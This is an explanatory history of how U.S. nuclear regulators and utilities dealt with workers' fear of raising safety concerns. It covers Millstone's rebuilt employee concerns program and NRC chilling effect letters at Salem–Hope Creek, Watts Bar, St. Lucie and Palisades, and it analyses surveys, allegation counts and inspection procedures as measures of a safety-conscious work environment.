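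The board's four members were the vice president of operations, the human resources director, the contracts manager and the manager responsible for the work environment. The chairman of the employee panel and a company lawyer attended ex officio. A board of managers will probably catch a careless supervisor, but it is less likely to stop a vice president, and it relies on what human resources tells it. A similar board at TVA approved the firing of Beth Wetzel in 2018.

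The board did not prevent every dispute. Around the time the board started, the company moved a maintenance manager to another department, and his staff complained that the decision was wrong. The NRC thought the company handled this case better from the start.

### The restart conditions and Little Harbor's grades

The company itself wrote the four conditions by which it and Little Harbor judged whether the work environment was ready for a restart. It had to show that:

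- employees were willing to raise concerns;
- managers were effective in evaluating, ranking and resolving them;
- the ECP was effective in dealing with issues that employees could not get resolved elsewhere;
- line managers could find and fix parts of the organization where the work environment was poor.

Little Harbor matched these conditions to its own list of 12 features of a strong safety culture and graded each one on a five-step scale from red to green. Any grade below plain yellow, the middle step, was too low for a restart. Little Harbor based the grades on interviews, program reviews and its own investigations. It interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, choosing people from every department.

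In July 1997 it reported that ECP staff were not following their own manual or always resolving concerns properly, and that some employees had lost confidence in the office. By December it told the Commission that the company was running the program effectively. In April 1998 it graded all four conditions acceptable and reported that 88% of the ECP users it had contacted would use the program again.

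Little Harbor still had reservations. By then it had given the company 111 recommendations, and it had not yet decided whether the company's response to 40 of them was good enough. It also noted that the company was devoting an extraordinary level of resources to the work environment, more than any plant could be expected to sustain.

The number of groups with a poor work environment is a less reliable measure. The company counted 33 in mid-1997 and nine by March 1998, but it had meanwhile stopped counting groups whose problems it caught early. The NRC warned that the number might no longer be useful.

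The best evidence of change is where workers took their concerns. The NRC recorded these figures, in which the numbers substantiated are as of April 1998:

| | 1996 | 1997 | January–February 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 | 47 |
| Of which the company substantiated | 53 | 109 | |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 |
| Company concerns for each NRC allegation | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

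The number of concerns raised with the company doubled in 1997, and the company still found about 55% of them justified. Many of the extra concerns were probably real problems that workers would earlier have kept to themselves, since the share should have fallen if most had been trivial. The company was judging its own cases, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many were valid.

Allegations to the NRC about Millstone did not fall in 1997, and the plant's 74 were the most for any nuclear plant that year. NRC staff did not take this as proof of a bad work environment, because managers were urging people to speak up and plants doing a lot of repair work tend to generate allegations. Workers may also have wanted the NRC to know about their concerns while it was deciding whether the plant could restart.

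### After the restart

On June 15, 1998, the Commission authorized Unit 3 to restart, and the unit was running again in July. In the autumn, allegations to the NRC fell substantially. NRC staff visited about every three weeks and found no sign that the company was returning to its earlier problems, according to the agency's *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1999). Most employees were still willing to raise concerns.

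The programs also showed signs of strain. The employee panel had taken on too much work, and the company was late in writing it a new charter. The company planned to hand some of the ECP's cases to human resources, but the two offices did not always share information. A personnel dispute had broken out inside the ECP. The staff admitted that the programs still had "some fragility", especially as the company was about to reorganize its management.

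The NRC staff nevertheless recommended in January 1999 that the Commission end the order. About six months had passed since the restart, the minimum the staff had said they would need. Little Harbor said it would support the decision. The company promised to keep hiring Little Harbor for occasional audits, and the staff did not object to lifting the one-year ban on further work. Several local residents had asked for the firm to stay because they trusted it. But lifting the ban weakened the safeguard, since a consultant that expects such bans to be lifted has more reason to please its client.

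The Commission voted to end the order in March 1999, with Chairman Shirley Jackson dissenting in part. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), she objected that the staff were relying on future audits to justify ending the order that made audits compulsory. She wanted to require them through a modified order or the plant's license until the company had finished reorganizing and the Commission had decided on Unit 2. Commissioner Greta Dicus replied that the company had earned the chance to show its commitment. Jackson had the better argument, given how often the company had failed to carry out its own plans before 1996.

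The commissioners also voted before the NRC had resolved the valve contractors' case. Its staff were still preparing enforcement action over possible retaliation and did not expect to issue it until after the vote.

### The ECP or the shutdown

Northeast Utilities had known since 1991 that its workers did not trust its managers, but it acted on this only when it could not restart its reactors otherwise. Unit 3 was shut for 27 months, and Christianity Today put the cost of repairs across the site at $1 billion or more. Unit 1 never reopened. The company canceled its dividend, replaced its top managers and faced what was expected to be the largest fine in the NRC's history (NS Energy). Most of the repair money went to the plant's equipment and design, but the losses gave executives a reason, which their predecessors had lacked, to support the ECP.

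The managers' ratings also suggest that the ECP was not the main cause of the improvement. The average rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997, but only to 5.80 by November 1997. Nearly all the gain came before the discipline board existed or the employee panel was working properly, while Little Harbor was still finding the ECP badly run. New executives and the shock of the shutdown better explain the gain, though the survey asked about leadership in general, not willingness to report hazards.

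The ECP probably had more effect on where workers took their concerns than on how many they raised. A shutdown brings in contractors and sends people looking for defects, so it could have increased the number of concerns by itself. It does not explain why workers took the additional ones to the company instead of the NRC. To handle them, the company needed an office with enough people to investigate and a reputation for keeping names confidential, which three or four staff without executive support could not have provided.

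The evidence that the improvement lasted is strongest up to March 1999, when Little Harbor was still involved and Unit 2 was still waiting for permission to restart. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Virginia Power later sent its own staff to coach Millstone's workers and introduced a safety manager and its own system for tracking performance. These changes make it hard to credit the rebuilt employee concerns program with the plant's later record.

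## Chilled work environments at Salem–Hope Creek and Watts Bar

The NRC could insist on a new concerns program at Millstone because the reactors there were shut down and needed its permission to restart. It had much less leverage over Salem–Hope Creek in New Jersey in 2004 and Watts Bar in Tennessee in 2016, where operators felt pressure from managers over how to run the plants. It sent the company at each site a public letter about the work environment.

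### How the NRC identifies a chilled work environment

The NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), a handbook for staff who deal with workers' concerns, distinguishes a chilling effect from a chilled work environment. A chilling effect occurs when an event, a decision or a manager's remark convinces one person or a few people that the company discourages raising safety concerns. A chilled work environment affects a whole group or the entire site. For example, if a technician stops filing condition reports after losing her overtime, she has felt a chilling effect, and if her crew stops too, the work environment may be chilled.

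A finding of a chilled environment does not require a victim or a motive, as a retaliation case does. The manual's examples include managers who praise people for limiting their concerns, insist on screening condition reports before workers file them, overemphasize the schedule, or send workers who raise concerns for psychological counseling. Some of these practices could be retaliation if a manager aimed them at one person, but most break no rule.

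The NRC does not tell an individual worker whether she was right to feel afraid. Staff judge only whether a reasonable person would have found the event chilling. For a group, they try to establish three things:

- how many workers are affected, and in which departments;
- which channels the workers hesitate to use;
- what kinds of concerns they are holding back.

As a rule of thumb, the NRC thinks managers may need to act if at least 20% of a group answer negatively. The threshold can vary with the group's work, so a smaller share might be enough among reactor operators.

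The NRC worries more about workers who avoid their supervisor or the corrective action program than about workers who avoid the ECP or the NRC itself. This is reasonable, since most concerns go through those first two channels. However, workers who also fear the ECP and the NRC have no channel left for raising concerns, and NRC staff become more concerned as more channels are affected.

The NRC can find that a work environment is chilled only if workers are holding back concerns about nuclear safety, quality or radiation. If workers in a department are afraid to complain about bullying but still report all their concerns about those subjects, the department does not qualify.

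Staff interview workers alone or in groups, without their managers present. For comparison, they may also interview workers in a department that nobody has complained about. They ask the resident inspectors what they have seen in daily meetings, because managers are used to having those inspectors in the room and are less likely to change their behavior.

Staff also compare the number of allegations from people on site with the median for all reactor sites over the same period. For a calendar year, they treat the median as at least three. The manual's thresholds depend on the size of the site:

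| Site | Allegations that call for a closer look | Number needed if the median is three |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | More than 2.25 times the median | 7 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,100 people | More than 3 times the median | 10 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,100 people | More than 4.5 times the median | 14 |

These counts are a weak guide by themselves, because badly frightened workers may not call the NRC either. Staff therefore also look at how much workers use the company's own programs and how many callers are anonymous. Staff should not assume that a person who makes many allegations speaks only for himself, since colleagues who are afraid to call may have asked him to call for them.

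In 2023 the NRC received 56 chilling effect concerns, 39% more than in 2022. They were the largest category of allegations about reactors, at 13% of the total. The departments most often named were operations, health physics (radiation protection) and security.

### What a chilling effect letter does

When the Labor Department or the NRC finds that a company retaliated against a worker, NRC staff normally write to the company to ask whether the case has made other workers afraid to raise concerns. Staff once called these letters chilling effect letters too. The NRC's 2014 *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* replaced that form with one for requesting information after a finding of discrimination. Staff now use "chilling effect letter" mainly for letters about a chilled work environment where nobody has proved retaliation.

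In a chilling effect letter, the NRC publicly notifies a company that it is concerned about the company's work environment. The NRC describes its evidence without identifying anyone who complained, and normally asks for a response within 30 days. The company has to explain how people independent of the affected department will assess the problem and how it will measure whether its remedies work. The NRC also asks the company to tell the affected workers about the letter, and publishes the company's reply.

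The letter puts pressure on the company through publicity and extra attention from inspectors, who follow the company's progress until the NRC closes the letter. It carries no fine. The NRC can close it once the company has made "reasonable progress", a lower standard than showing that workers now feel free to speak. If the environment is bad enough, the agency can order an independent evaluation or outside oversight, as it did at Millstone.

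NRC staff have to be careful about sending these letters. The manual incorporates the point NEI made in 1997, that wrongly finding a bad environment could damage a healthy one, and tells staff to give the most weight to whether the company is already fixing the problem promptly. Two plants with equally frightened workers could therefore be treated differently if managers at only one of them acknowledge the problem and are fixing it.

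Florida Power & Light's St. Lucie plant shows how a company can benefit from admitting to a chilled work environment. The NRC confirmed allegations of one in the plant's operations department in its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. An NRC spokesman told Straight Arrow News that the company had identified the problem first and that the agency confirmed it in June 2024 (*Florida nuclear plant workers feared retaliation over safety concerns*). NRC staff found no such problem in four other departments, including engineering and maintenance. Inspectors returned in March 2025 and found that the plant had taken measurable steps to improve.

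The utility told The Tributary, a Florida news outlet, that the NRC had not cited it for a violation because the utility was already correcting the problem. That explanation is incomplete because a chilled environment does not by itself break an NRC rule.

### Kymn Harvin and the Salem and Hope Creek reactors

Public Service Enterprise Group (PSEG) ran three reactors on one site in southern New Jersey, two at Salem and one at Hope Creek. Workers had complained to the NRC about the company before Kymn Harvin did. An index of records that the NRC released under the Freedom of Information Act lists a December 2002 letter whose writer thought PSEG had created a hostile work environment in which safety issues could not be properly resolved. The agency was also investigating whether the company had discriminated against a senior engineer for using the corrective action program, and its investigators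 finished their report in July 2003.

PSEG dismissed Harvin in 2003. By May she was in a legal dispute with the company, according to another index of NRC records. She also told the agency that workers at the plants did not feel free to raise safety concerns. That September, NRC staff recorded an allegation of "significant problems" with the safety-conscious work environment at the two stations.

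In late 2003 the NRC began a special review. In a January 2005 letter to the Union of Concerned Scientists, answering a complaint that its investigations were too slow, the NRC said that information from Harvin and others, together with its own inspections, had led to the review. NRC staff interviewed numerous current and former employees at different levels, who described several events in which operators and senior managers had disagreed over how to run the plant, especially when the decision affected whether a reactor kept operating or an outage stayed on schedule.

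On January 28, 2004, before the NRC had finished its review, regional administrator Hubert Miller wrote to E. James Ferland, PSEG's chairman and chief executive. In the NRC's *Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2004), Miller said that the interviews raised questions about how open managers were to opposing views and how well the corrective action program worked. He asked PSEG to make its own in-depth assessment and send a plan within 30 days.

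Miller wrote that the work environment could become chilled if PSEG left these disputes unresolved, but he did not say that it already was. In notes prepared for the press, his staff wrote that the NRC had found no serious safety violations and no "breakdown in the work environment". They also rejected a comparison with Davis-Besse, because Salem and Hope Creek had operated with good safety margins. Under the 2016 manual, the NRC sends a chilling effect letter only after concluding that a chilled environment exists, so Miller's letter might not qualify as one today.

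The NRC was right to write early, but the mild wording also left PSEG free to think that it mainly had a communication problem.

PSEG had surveyed its workers before Miller wrote, and on February 27 Ferland (2004) sent the NRC a plan for further work, *PSEG Plan for Assessing and Improving the Work Environment*. By the summer, an NRC official reported in an email, *Issuance of the Salem and Hope Creek Work Environment Letter*, that several company assessments had largely matched the agency's findings. The assessments found that staff and managers were both frustrated with unreliable equipment, and that the problem was partly due to poor maintenance planning and poor use of the stations' corrective action program.

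Unrepaired equipment probably explains how schedule pressure led workers to keep quiet about problems. When a plant leaves equipment unrepaired, its operators must repeatedly decide whether they can safely run the reactor without it. Each time, an operator who wants to shut down for a repair is asking managers to lose revenue. If the managers overrule him or agree with obvious reluctance, his colleagues may hesitate to raise the next problem. The original defect then stays unrepaired and causes another argument a few months later. Managers who were frustrated by the same equipment may not have noticed that they were discouraging people from reporting problems with it.

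The NRC had already criticized PSEG in both of its regular 2003 assessments for failing to find and fix problems, but had treated this as a weakness in the company's processes. The interviews suggested that the failure was also affecting what people were willing to say.

On June 25, 2004, PSEG promised to send the NRC figures on the work environment every quarter and to assess its culture periodically for several years. It also committed substantial money to improving the stations. The NRC asked for and obtained further commitments in a July telephone call. It also sent the company letters about the review, including a status letter in May (NRC, 2004).

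On October 10, 2004, an eight-inch steam pipe broke at Hope Creek. Nobody was hurt, and radiation in the turbine building stayed below 2% of federal limits, according to The News Journal (2004). PSEG kept the reactor shut down, moved up its refueling and promised not to restart the reactor until the company understood the cause. Two days after the break, Harvin began emailing the NRC about how the station's managers and staff had responded. In a reply that November, the NRC (2004) summarized her view that, based on what workers had told her, PSEG had not improved the work environment.

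ISHN's *More safety culture problems in nuke industry* reported that a PSEG executive named Bakken told the NRC at a meeting on December 2, "We're making fragile progress." In a letter in the NRC's files, the Union of Concerned Scientists called that meeting an implicit admission that workers had endured "dark ages" of neglect and oppression. It also accused the NRC of unjust treatment of workers who had taken risks to report problems.

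Exelon, a large nuclear operator, was due to start running the three reactors on January 17, 2005, under a merger agreement with PSEG. New managers and better maintenance could therefore be as responsible for any later improvement as the NRC's letter.

### The control room at Watts Bar

In 2015 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was running one reactor at Watts Bar and preparing to operate a second. Late that year, after receiving information from inspections and allegations, the NRC began to review whether workers in the operations department felt free to raise safety concerns. In early January 2016 someone reported the same problem to TVA's employee concerns program. The NRC held a public meeting with TVA on March 22 and sent it a chilling effect letter the next day.

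The NRC found that operators did not feel they could use all the available channels without retaliation. According to an NRC press release (2016), people outside the control room may also have unduly influenced or even directed some licensed operators. The Chattanoogan's *NRC Schedules TVA Update Meeting On* (2017) identifies these people as TVA managers.

This was a serious finding because the NRC licenses reactor operators individually, and they have the final say over the reactor. At Watts Bar the pressure seems to have come partly from the outage control center, which coordinates work while a reactor is shut down. Its staff have a schedule to keep, which the operators may have to delay if equipment is not ready. In February 2016 a TVA vice president reminded the center's staff that control room operators have the final say. On April 11 the site vice president told the whole plant the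 same thing.

TVA accepted the NRC's conclusion. Its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016), sent on April 22, also reported perceptions that managers put production ahead of safety. TVA's chief nuclear officer told staff that managers had not listened properly to the operators while trying to raise performance standards.

TVA reviewed what its monitoring had missed. Employee surveys in 2014 and 2015 had shown that some operators lacked confidence in the corrective action program, and survey results for operating shifts had shown recurring gaps over about 18 months. TVA concluded that it had missed opportunities in the corrective action program, the ECP, a panel that monitored safety culture, and its follow-up on issues raised by its safety review board.

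TVA nevertheless thought these programs could have caught the change only in a "very narrow time period", November and December 2015. This is hard to reconcile with the 18 months of poor survey results. The surveys may have measured only dissatisfaction with repairs, and workers may have become afraid later. But TVA's own reviewers thought the lack of confidence could have made some workers less willing to document their concerns.

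TVA changed the plant's leadership in March. The vice president in charge of the second reactor's construction project became site vice president, and his predecessor moved to a planning role with a more senior title. An experienced executive came in temporarily to attend meetings, watch how managers behaved and report to TVA's senior executives. TVA also planned regular observations of the control room, site-wide training, and a new executive review board to check whether proposed discipline was retaliatory and how it might affect other workers.

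TVA tried to keep the investigation independent. It hired two outside specialists to investigate the original complaint to the ECP, though one was a former TVA employee who had managed a concerns program. Most members of the team that answered the NRC's letter came from other TVA sites or its corporate offices, and one was a retired NRC regional administrator. But Watts Bar's ECP manager joined the root cause team, which had to determine, among other things, why the ECP had failed to alert managers.

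According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, TVA's inspector general later discovered that the ECP, not the independent investigators, had written the executive summary of the investigators' report. Executives often read only the summary, so the ECP, which was itself under criticism, could influence what they learned about the case.

He also rejected the idea that the problem was confined to operations. His investigators heard many claims of harassment, intimidation or retaliation in other departments. In 2016 surveys, only 36% of the maintenance department felt free to report problems and concerns. Even if half of the other 64% had no opinion, the negative share would be 32%, well above the NRC's 20% mark.

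Work environments at other TVA plants appeared better. TVA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) interviewed operators at Sequoyah, who generally felt free to raise concerns, with only one exception on nuclear issues. The OIG also reviewed operators at Browns Ferry. *Work Environment for Nuclear Oversight* covered TVA's internal safety oversight group, where Beth Wetzel and three colleagues later alleged retaliation.

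The NRC inspected Watts Bar again in September 2016 and included the work environment in its review, according to a letter from the NRC (2016) to TVA. The following spring, the NRC (2017) judged that the plant's audits and self-assessments adequately supported nuclear safety. Its inspectors interviewed workers again about raising concerns. But the matter was still open in November 2017, 19 months after the chilled work environment letter, when the agency held a public meeting to hear about TVA's progress and discuss further oversight, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (2017).

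### Why managers did not act sooner

At both sites, workers told the NRC about the problem before their company did anything effective. A company can notice a chilled environment first, as happened at St. Lucie. The NRC writes letters about chilled work environments when it doubts that a company has recognized its problem or can fix it, so plants that catch the problem early are less likely to receive one.

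PSEG had warning signs in its surveys, repeated cases of unrepaired equipment and two critical assessments from the NRC. TVA had them in survey results broken down by department. As at Davis-Besse, nobody put the signs together. But at PSEG and TVA the signs were about managers' own behavior, so the managers reading them had a reason to prefer another explanation.

A manager under schedule pressure may think he is asking operators hard questions while they hear an order. He can also point out that nearly every plant, including the safest, runs to a tight schedule. Miller acknowledged in 2004 that schedule pressure "does not, by itself, lead to safety concerns". The important factors seem to have been how managers reacted when an operator objected, and whether anybody went back afterwards to explain the decision or admit that the operator had been right.

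The move from one reactor to two put a further strain on TVA, which asked its investigators to consider whether operators had more work than the department could handle. Overworked people have less time to write reports, and their managers have less patience with objections. Overwork could therefore have led to both the shortcuts and the operators' silence, without anyone intending to frighten them.

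It is difficult to tell which remedy changed workers' behavior at either site because PSEG and TVA carried out many at once, and most of their early evidence was a list of completed actions. TVA planned to have its ECP survey 10% of the operations department every month for a year. In a department of 100 people, that would mean ten answers a month, so two frightened operators would be enough to reach the NRC's 20% mark. If one of them was too afraid to answer honestly, the result would fall below it. The survey also depended on operators trusting the ECP, and that trust was one of the things it was supposed to measure.

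The most promising steps were probably those that operators could check for themselves. An operator can tell on his next shift whether the outage center accepts his decision, and can see whether the company has repaired a pump. A skeptical worker can dismiss posters and training sessions much more easily. New managers may also help, because workers can give them a chance without having to forgive anyone. At Watts Bar, however, the new site vice president came from the project that was adding to the operators' workload.

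TVA reported in April 2016 that its first measures had done some good, but that it was also receiving negative feedback through the corrective action program. The negative feedback was arguably the better sign, because it showed that at least some workers were willing to criticize the company's response in writing, using the system they had distrusted.

### TVA's earlier promises

TVA had faced similar problems before. In 1985 it hired outsiders to interview the Watts Bar workforce, and in 2009 it agreed to a confirmatory order covering all its nuclear plants. In its 2016 letter, the NRC asked TVA to check how well the measures in that order had worked.

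| What TVA had to do under the 2009 order | What TVA found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Review proposed discipline in advance, for retaliation and for its effect on other workers | Its procedure was not fully consistent with the industry's best practices |
| Explain the NRC's rule against retaliation in a booklet for employees | It had updated the booklet by the end of 2010, then discontinued it in 2013 |
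| Analyze trends in the work environment about every quarter until the end of 2013 | It had done so, but needed to check whether the panel that took over was effective |
| Commission two independent safety culture surveys by the end of 2013 | It had done so, but needed to check whether later surveys were effective |

TVA largely did what it had promised. But several of the duties ended in 2013, and in 2014 its surveys began to show that operators distrusted the corrective action program. The timing suggests that TVA could complete the order's tasks without making lasting changes to how its managers treated objections. It does not prove that the end of the order caused the distrust, since TVA was also preparing to start a second reactor.

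The NRC could respond by making such orders last longer, or by ending them only when independent surveys show that workers feel free to speak. Shirley Jackson wanted a similar safeguard at Millstone in 1999, when she voted to keep outside audits compulsory. But a company whose release depends on survey results has a strong reason to influence the answers. An open-ended order would also cost money at plants that have improved.

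Problems of this kind can persist at the same sites for decades. The NRC (1997) named the five plants with the most allegations in the first eight months of fiscal year 1996: Millstone, St. Lucie, San Onofre, Salem and Watts Bar. Apart from Millstone, three of them have since appeared in this history: Salem in 2004, Watts Bar in 2016 and St. Lucie in 2024. Five plants are too few to prove much, and the NRC may watch sites with a bad reputation more closely. But most of the managers must have changed between 1996 and those later findings, and at least at Watts Bar the company had repeatedly promised to do better.

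In 2016 Sequoyah's operators generally felt free to speak up and Watts Bar's did not, although they worked for the same utility under the same 2009 order, so the company as a whole doesn't fully explain the problem either. A corporate policy or a companywide average could easily have hidden the difference. In March 2018, four months after the public meeting on Watts Bar, Erin Henderson's complaint to Joseph Shea began TVA's next dispute with the NRC over retaliation.

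## How to tell whether a safety-conscious work environment exists

The number of complaints workers make to the NRC does not by itself show whether a nuclear plant has a safety-conscious work environment. A plant may go a year without a complaint because workers tell their supervisors about problems and the supervisors fix them, or because workers have learned to keep quiet. A rise in complaints may mean that the plant has more problems or that workers feel safer reporting them.

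In its 2005 guidance, the NRC acknowledged that no single indicator is enough to identify a weak work environment. Companies and inspectors therefore combine several measures, some based on asking workers how they feel and others on counting what workers do when they find a problem.

### Surveys, interviews and focus groups

A survey can reach everyone at a site in the same week, let people answer anonymously, and allow comparisons between departments and years. The NRC suggests asking workers whether they know the ways to raise a concern, would use them, and think managers can detect and prevent retaliation. It also advises companies to have someone independent of the surveyed group run the survey, let people answer during working hours, leave space for comments, and tell the workforce the results.

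Companies need separate results for each department, because fear of speaking up can be concentrated in one, as the NRC found in Watts Bar's operations department in 2016. A site-wide average can miss this. Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers, and 30 of the 40 people in one department are afraid to speak up, as are 5% of everyone else. The figure for the whole site is under 8%, well below the 20% at which the NRC thinks managers may need to act, but the figure for that department is 75%.

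Survey results can also mislead when many workers don't respond. If 30 of a department's 50 workers answer and three say they are afraid to raise concerns, the result is 10%. But if ten of the 20 who didn't answer are also afraid, the true figure is 26%. Surveys record only what people say they would do. A worker may honestly report that he feels free to speak because he has never had to raise a concern that would delay a restart.

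Confidential interviews can reveal why people are reluctant to raise concerns. The NRC suggests that its inspectors ask whether it is worth the time to report a problem, whether a supervisor has to approve the report, and how managers react when a safety concern delays the schedule. The last question is especially useful because workers can answer it by describing something that happened, without having to admit that they are afraid. But interviews take time, so inspectors can speak to only some of the workforce, and the interviewer knows who is talking.

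In a focus group, one person's story may prompt others to tell theirs, and the inspectors can find out whether several people are worried about the same manager. But everyone in the room hears what each person says. The NRC puts only people of the same supervisory level in a group and requires the inspector leading it to have training, but neither rule helps a worker who is afraid of her own colleagues.

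### What the counts can show

The number of concerns that reach an employee concerns program (ECP) is hard to interpret on its own. It is more useful when compared with the number of allegations that workers took to the NRC, as at Millstone. Companies can make the same comparison for retaliation complaints alone.

The share of condition reports that workers leave unsigned can indicate how safe they feel about giving their names. But it can also fall because workers become more afraid. Suppose workers file 100 reports on a sensitive subject and leave 20 unsigned. If ten of the workers who didn't sign become too frightened to report at all, the unsigned share falls from 20% to 11%.

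Allegations to the NRC from workers who never told the company are a more direct sign of distrust. NRC staff can look for a pattern in what callers say about whether they went to the company first. But some workers have other reasons for going to the NRC first, and the measure misses workers who also fear the NRC or think it would do nothing.

Two other measures do not require workers to describe their feelings. One is who discovers the plant's important problems. If equipment failures or outside inspectors reveal most of them, the staff either did not notice the problems or did not report them. The other is how long concerns wait for an answer. Long waits would help explain why the mechanics with the sticking valve kept quiet even though they were not afraid of anyone.

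### Allegations at Palisades, Watts Bar and Salem–Hope Creek

The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* counts allegations from a site's current and former employees and contractors, and from anonymous callers. Its last column covers nine months.

| Site | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Watts Bar | 7 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
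| Salem–Hope Creek | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| St. Lucie | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |

Palisades looks by far the most worrying of the four in 2026. Its 12 allegations in the first nine months were the most at any reactor site and nearly five times the average of 2.5 at the other 23 sites that had at least one allegation in every period. In 2025, Palisades had more than twice those sites' average of 3.3.

Chance could explain the 2025 figure. If every site averaged four allegations a year and each arrived independently, about one site in 20 would record eight or more in a given year, or two or three sites out of 50. Chance does not plausibly explain 12 allegations in nine months, which would happen at such a site in about one of every 14,000 nine-month periods. But allegations are not really independent, since one worker may call several times and one bad week may prompt several colleagues to call.

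Allegation counts also need to be compared with the size of the workforce. Palisades closed in 2022, and its owner, Holtec, now has more than 1,000 people there, according to The National. If, hypothetically, only 250 people worked at the site in 2023, one allegation that year would be a rate of four per 1,000 workers. Twelve allegations in nine months from 1,000 workers is an annual rate of 16 per 1,000. The rate would then have risen fourfold, while the annualized count rose sixteenfold.

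The thresholds in the NRC's *Allegation Manual* also depend on a site's size. When the median is three allegations per site, a site with one reactor needs a closer look at seven allegations, and a site with 800 to 1,100 people needs one at ten. Palisades has one reactor and more than 1,000 people, so either threshold could apply. It passed seven allegations in 2025 but did not pass ten until 2026.

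Restart work can also generate allegations, as NRC staff acknowledged at Millstone in 1997. The new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had 29 allegations in 2022, when the company was still building them, and two in the first nine months of 2026.

The other sites' counts are harder to interpret. Watts Bar's fell from 11 to three in two years, which could be a sign of progress or a sign that workers had given up. Salem–Hope Creek's numbers are too small and steady to show much. St. Lucie had only four allegations in 2023 and 21 in 2024, the year the NRC confirmed a chilled work environment in its operations department, so an annual table would have given no warning.

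### The NRC's routine and special inspections

The NRC routinely checks work environments under Inspection Procedure 71152, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026). Most of the procedure concerns the corrective action program. Inspectors look for trends twice a year and follow up selected problems in depth, and a team visits each site every three years. The procedure also aims to confirm that the licensee has established a safety-conscious work environment.

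To assess the work environment, inspectors interview mostly non-supervisors from different departments, including contractors who have been on site for at least six months. They ask whether people are willing to raise concerns, whether they know of ways to do so outside line management, and whether they have experienced or heard of retaliation. According to the inspection procedure, people may also hold back because they are working too much overtime, do not want to create more work, or have seen earlier problems go unfixed.

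The procedure's examples of warning signs include several people in one work group hesitating to raise concerns with certain managers, and a jump in allegations to at least double the industry average. Palisades reached that level in 2025, judging by the 23 sites with complete figures. A third example, allegations at more than three times the average for two years running, is much less likely to happen by chance.

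If inspectors find signs that employees are reluctant to speak up, the NRC can conduct a special inspection under Procedure 93100, *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup*. Under the 2021 version, the team first reviews 18 months of records, including allegations to the NRC, the ECP's files and condition reports. It looks for direct evidence of fear and for conditions that could cause it, such as schedule pressure or large backlogs. It may also watch supervisors with their staff, for example in the briefing before a job.

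The team then holds focus groups, each with eight to 12 members of one work group. A session lasts about an hour, with one inspector leading and another taking notes. The inspectors choose the members at random from the site's organization charts, so managers cannot pick the people they expect to be positive. The inspectors also interview individuals for about half an hour each, including the ECP manager, the supervisors involved and the workers who raised the original concern. They ask whether anyone has had a bad response to a condition report, and whether anything in the past 18 months might have discouraged people from speaking up.

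The inspectors report what they hear in aggregate so that readers cannot identify individuals. A worker who wants an answer to a particular concern has to contact the inspectors separately, and the NRC then treats the concern as an allegation.

Under the 2021 text, interviewing 10% to 20% of each work group is sufficient. In a department of 40 people, that is four to eight. Suppose eight of the 40 are afraid to raise concerns. If the inspectors choose four people at random, there is a 39% chance that they will miss all eight. If they choose eight people, the chance is still 14%. They would do better to interview most of a small department, especially one where the records already suggest a problem.

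### The two chilled departments at Palisades

On July 20, 2026, the NRC began a Procedure 93100 inspection at Palisades, prompted by its routine inspections and other information. The three inspectors included the manager of the agency's safety culture program and a senior resident inspector. They reviewed records, watched people work and interviewed staff, finishing on September 3.

The NRC reported the results in an October 13 letter to Fadi Diya, Holtec's chief nuclear officer, published with its *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026). The inspectors found no violations and judged that most people at the plant felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns without fear of retaliation. But they found a chilled work environment in the supply chain and quality assurance departments, where employees hesitated to use all the available channels for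 raising concerns. In its press release, the NRC (2026) called the letter a chilling effect letter.

Supply chain and quality assurance departments both exist partly to find other people's mistakes. Supply chain staff buy the plant's parts and may be the first to notice that a supplier's paperwork is wrong. If quality assurance staff are afraid to speak, workers in other departments who would take concerns to them also lose a way to raise those concerns.

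The letter criticized the plant's leaders for missing earlier signs of the problem in the corrective action program, the ECP and other sources. Their actions by the time of the inspection had not solved it. TVA came to a similar conclusion about its own monitoring at Watts Bar in 2016.

The letter did not name radiation protection as a chilled department, so fear is less likely to explain why staff failed to write condition reports during radiation work in February.

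The NRC did not think the findings should affect the restart. It acknowledged that both departments do work vital to safety, but pointed to other protections, including independent checks of work, supervision and cooperation between departments. It also found that staff throughout the plant followed procedures and knew to stop and ask when they were unsure. This reasoning is convincing for the plant as a whole but weaker for quality assurance, because that department does some of the independent checking. Supervision is also a weak safeguard if employees are afraid to raise concerns with their supervisors.

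Critics were not reassured, partly because of other events at the plant. On August 30 a fuel assembly tipped over while staff were loading the reactor, and Holtec had to stop. Because of the damage, the usual machine could not lift the assembly out, so Holtec asked the NRC to approve a new method on an emergency basis, without a public hearing. Some residents asked the agency to slow down. WVPE's *Regulators approve plan to remove damaged fuel assembly at Palisades* (2026) reports that the NRC approved the plan the same week it sent the letter on the work environment, while it was still investigating why the assembly had tipped.

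Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises the group Don't Waste Michigan, told The National that this was "ironic". He claimed that more than half the people in the two departments thought managers would fire them for raising concerns. The NRC described them more mildly in its letter, as "hesitant". Kevin Kamps, the group's executive director, warned that the restart risked a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. The inspection findings do not support that prediction. But the critics' concern about timing is reasonable, because a restart depends heavily on parts and on checks of past work, and the two departments are responsible for both.

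The NRC asked Holtec to tell the workforce about the letter and to have an independent organization experienced in such assessments evaluate the work environment. Within 30 days, Holtec was to send a plan that addressed, among other things, whether other departments had the same problem, how the company would measure its progress, and whether the ECP and corrective action program were working.

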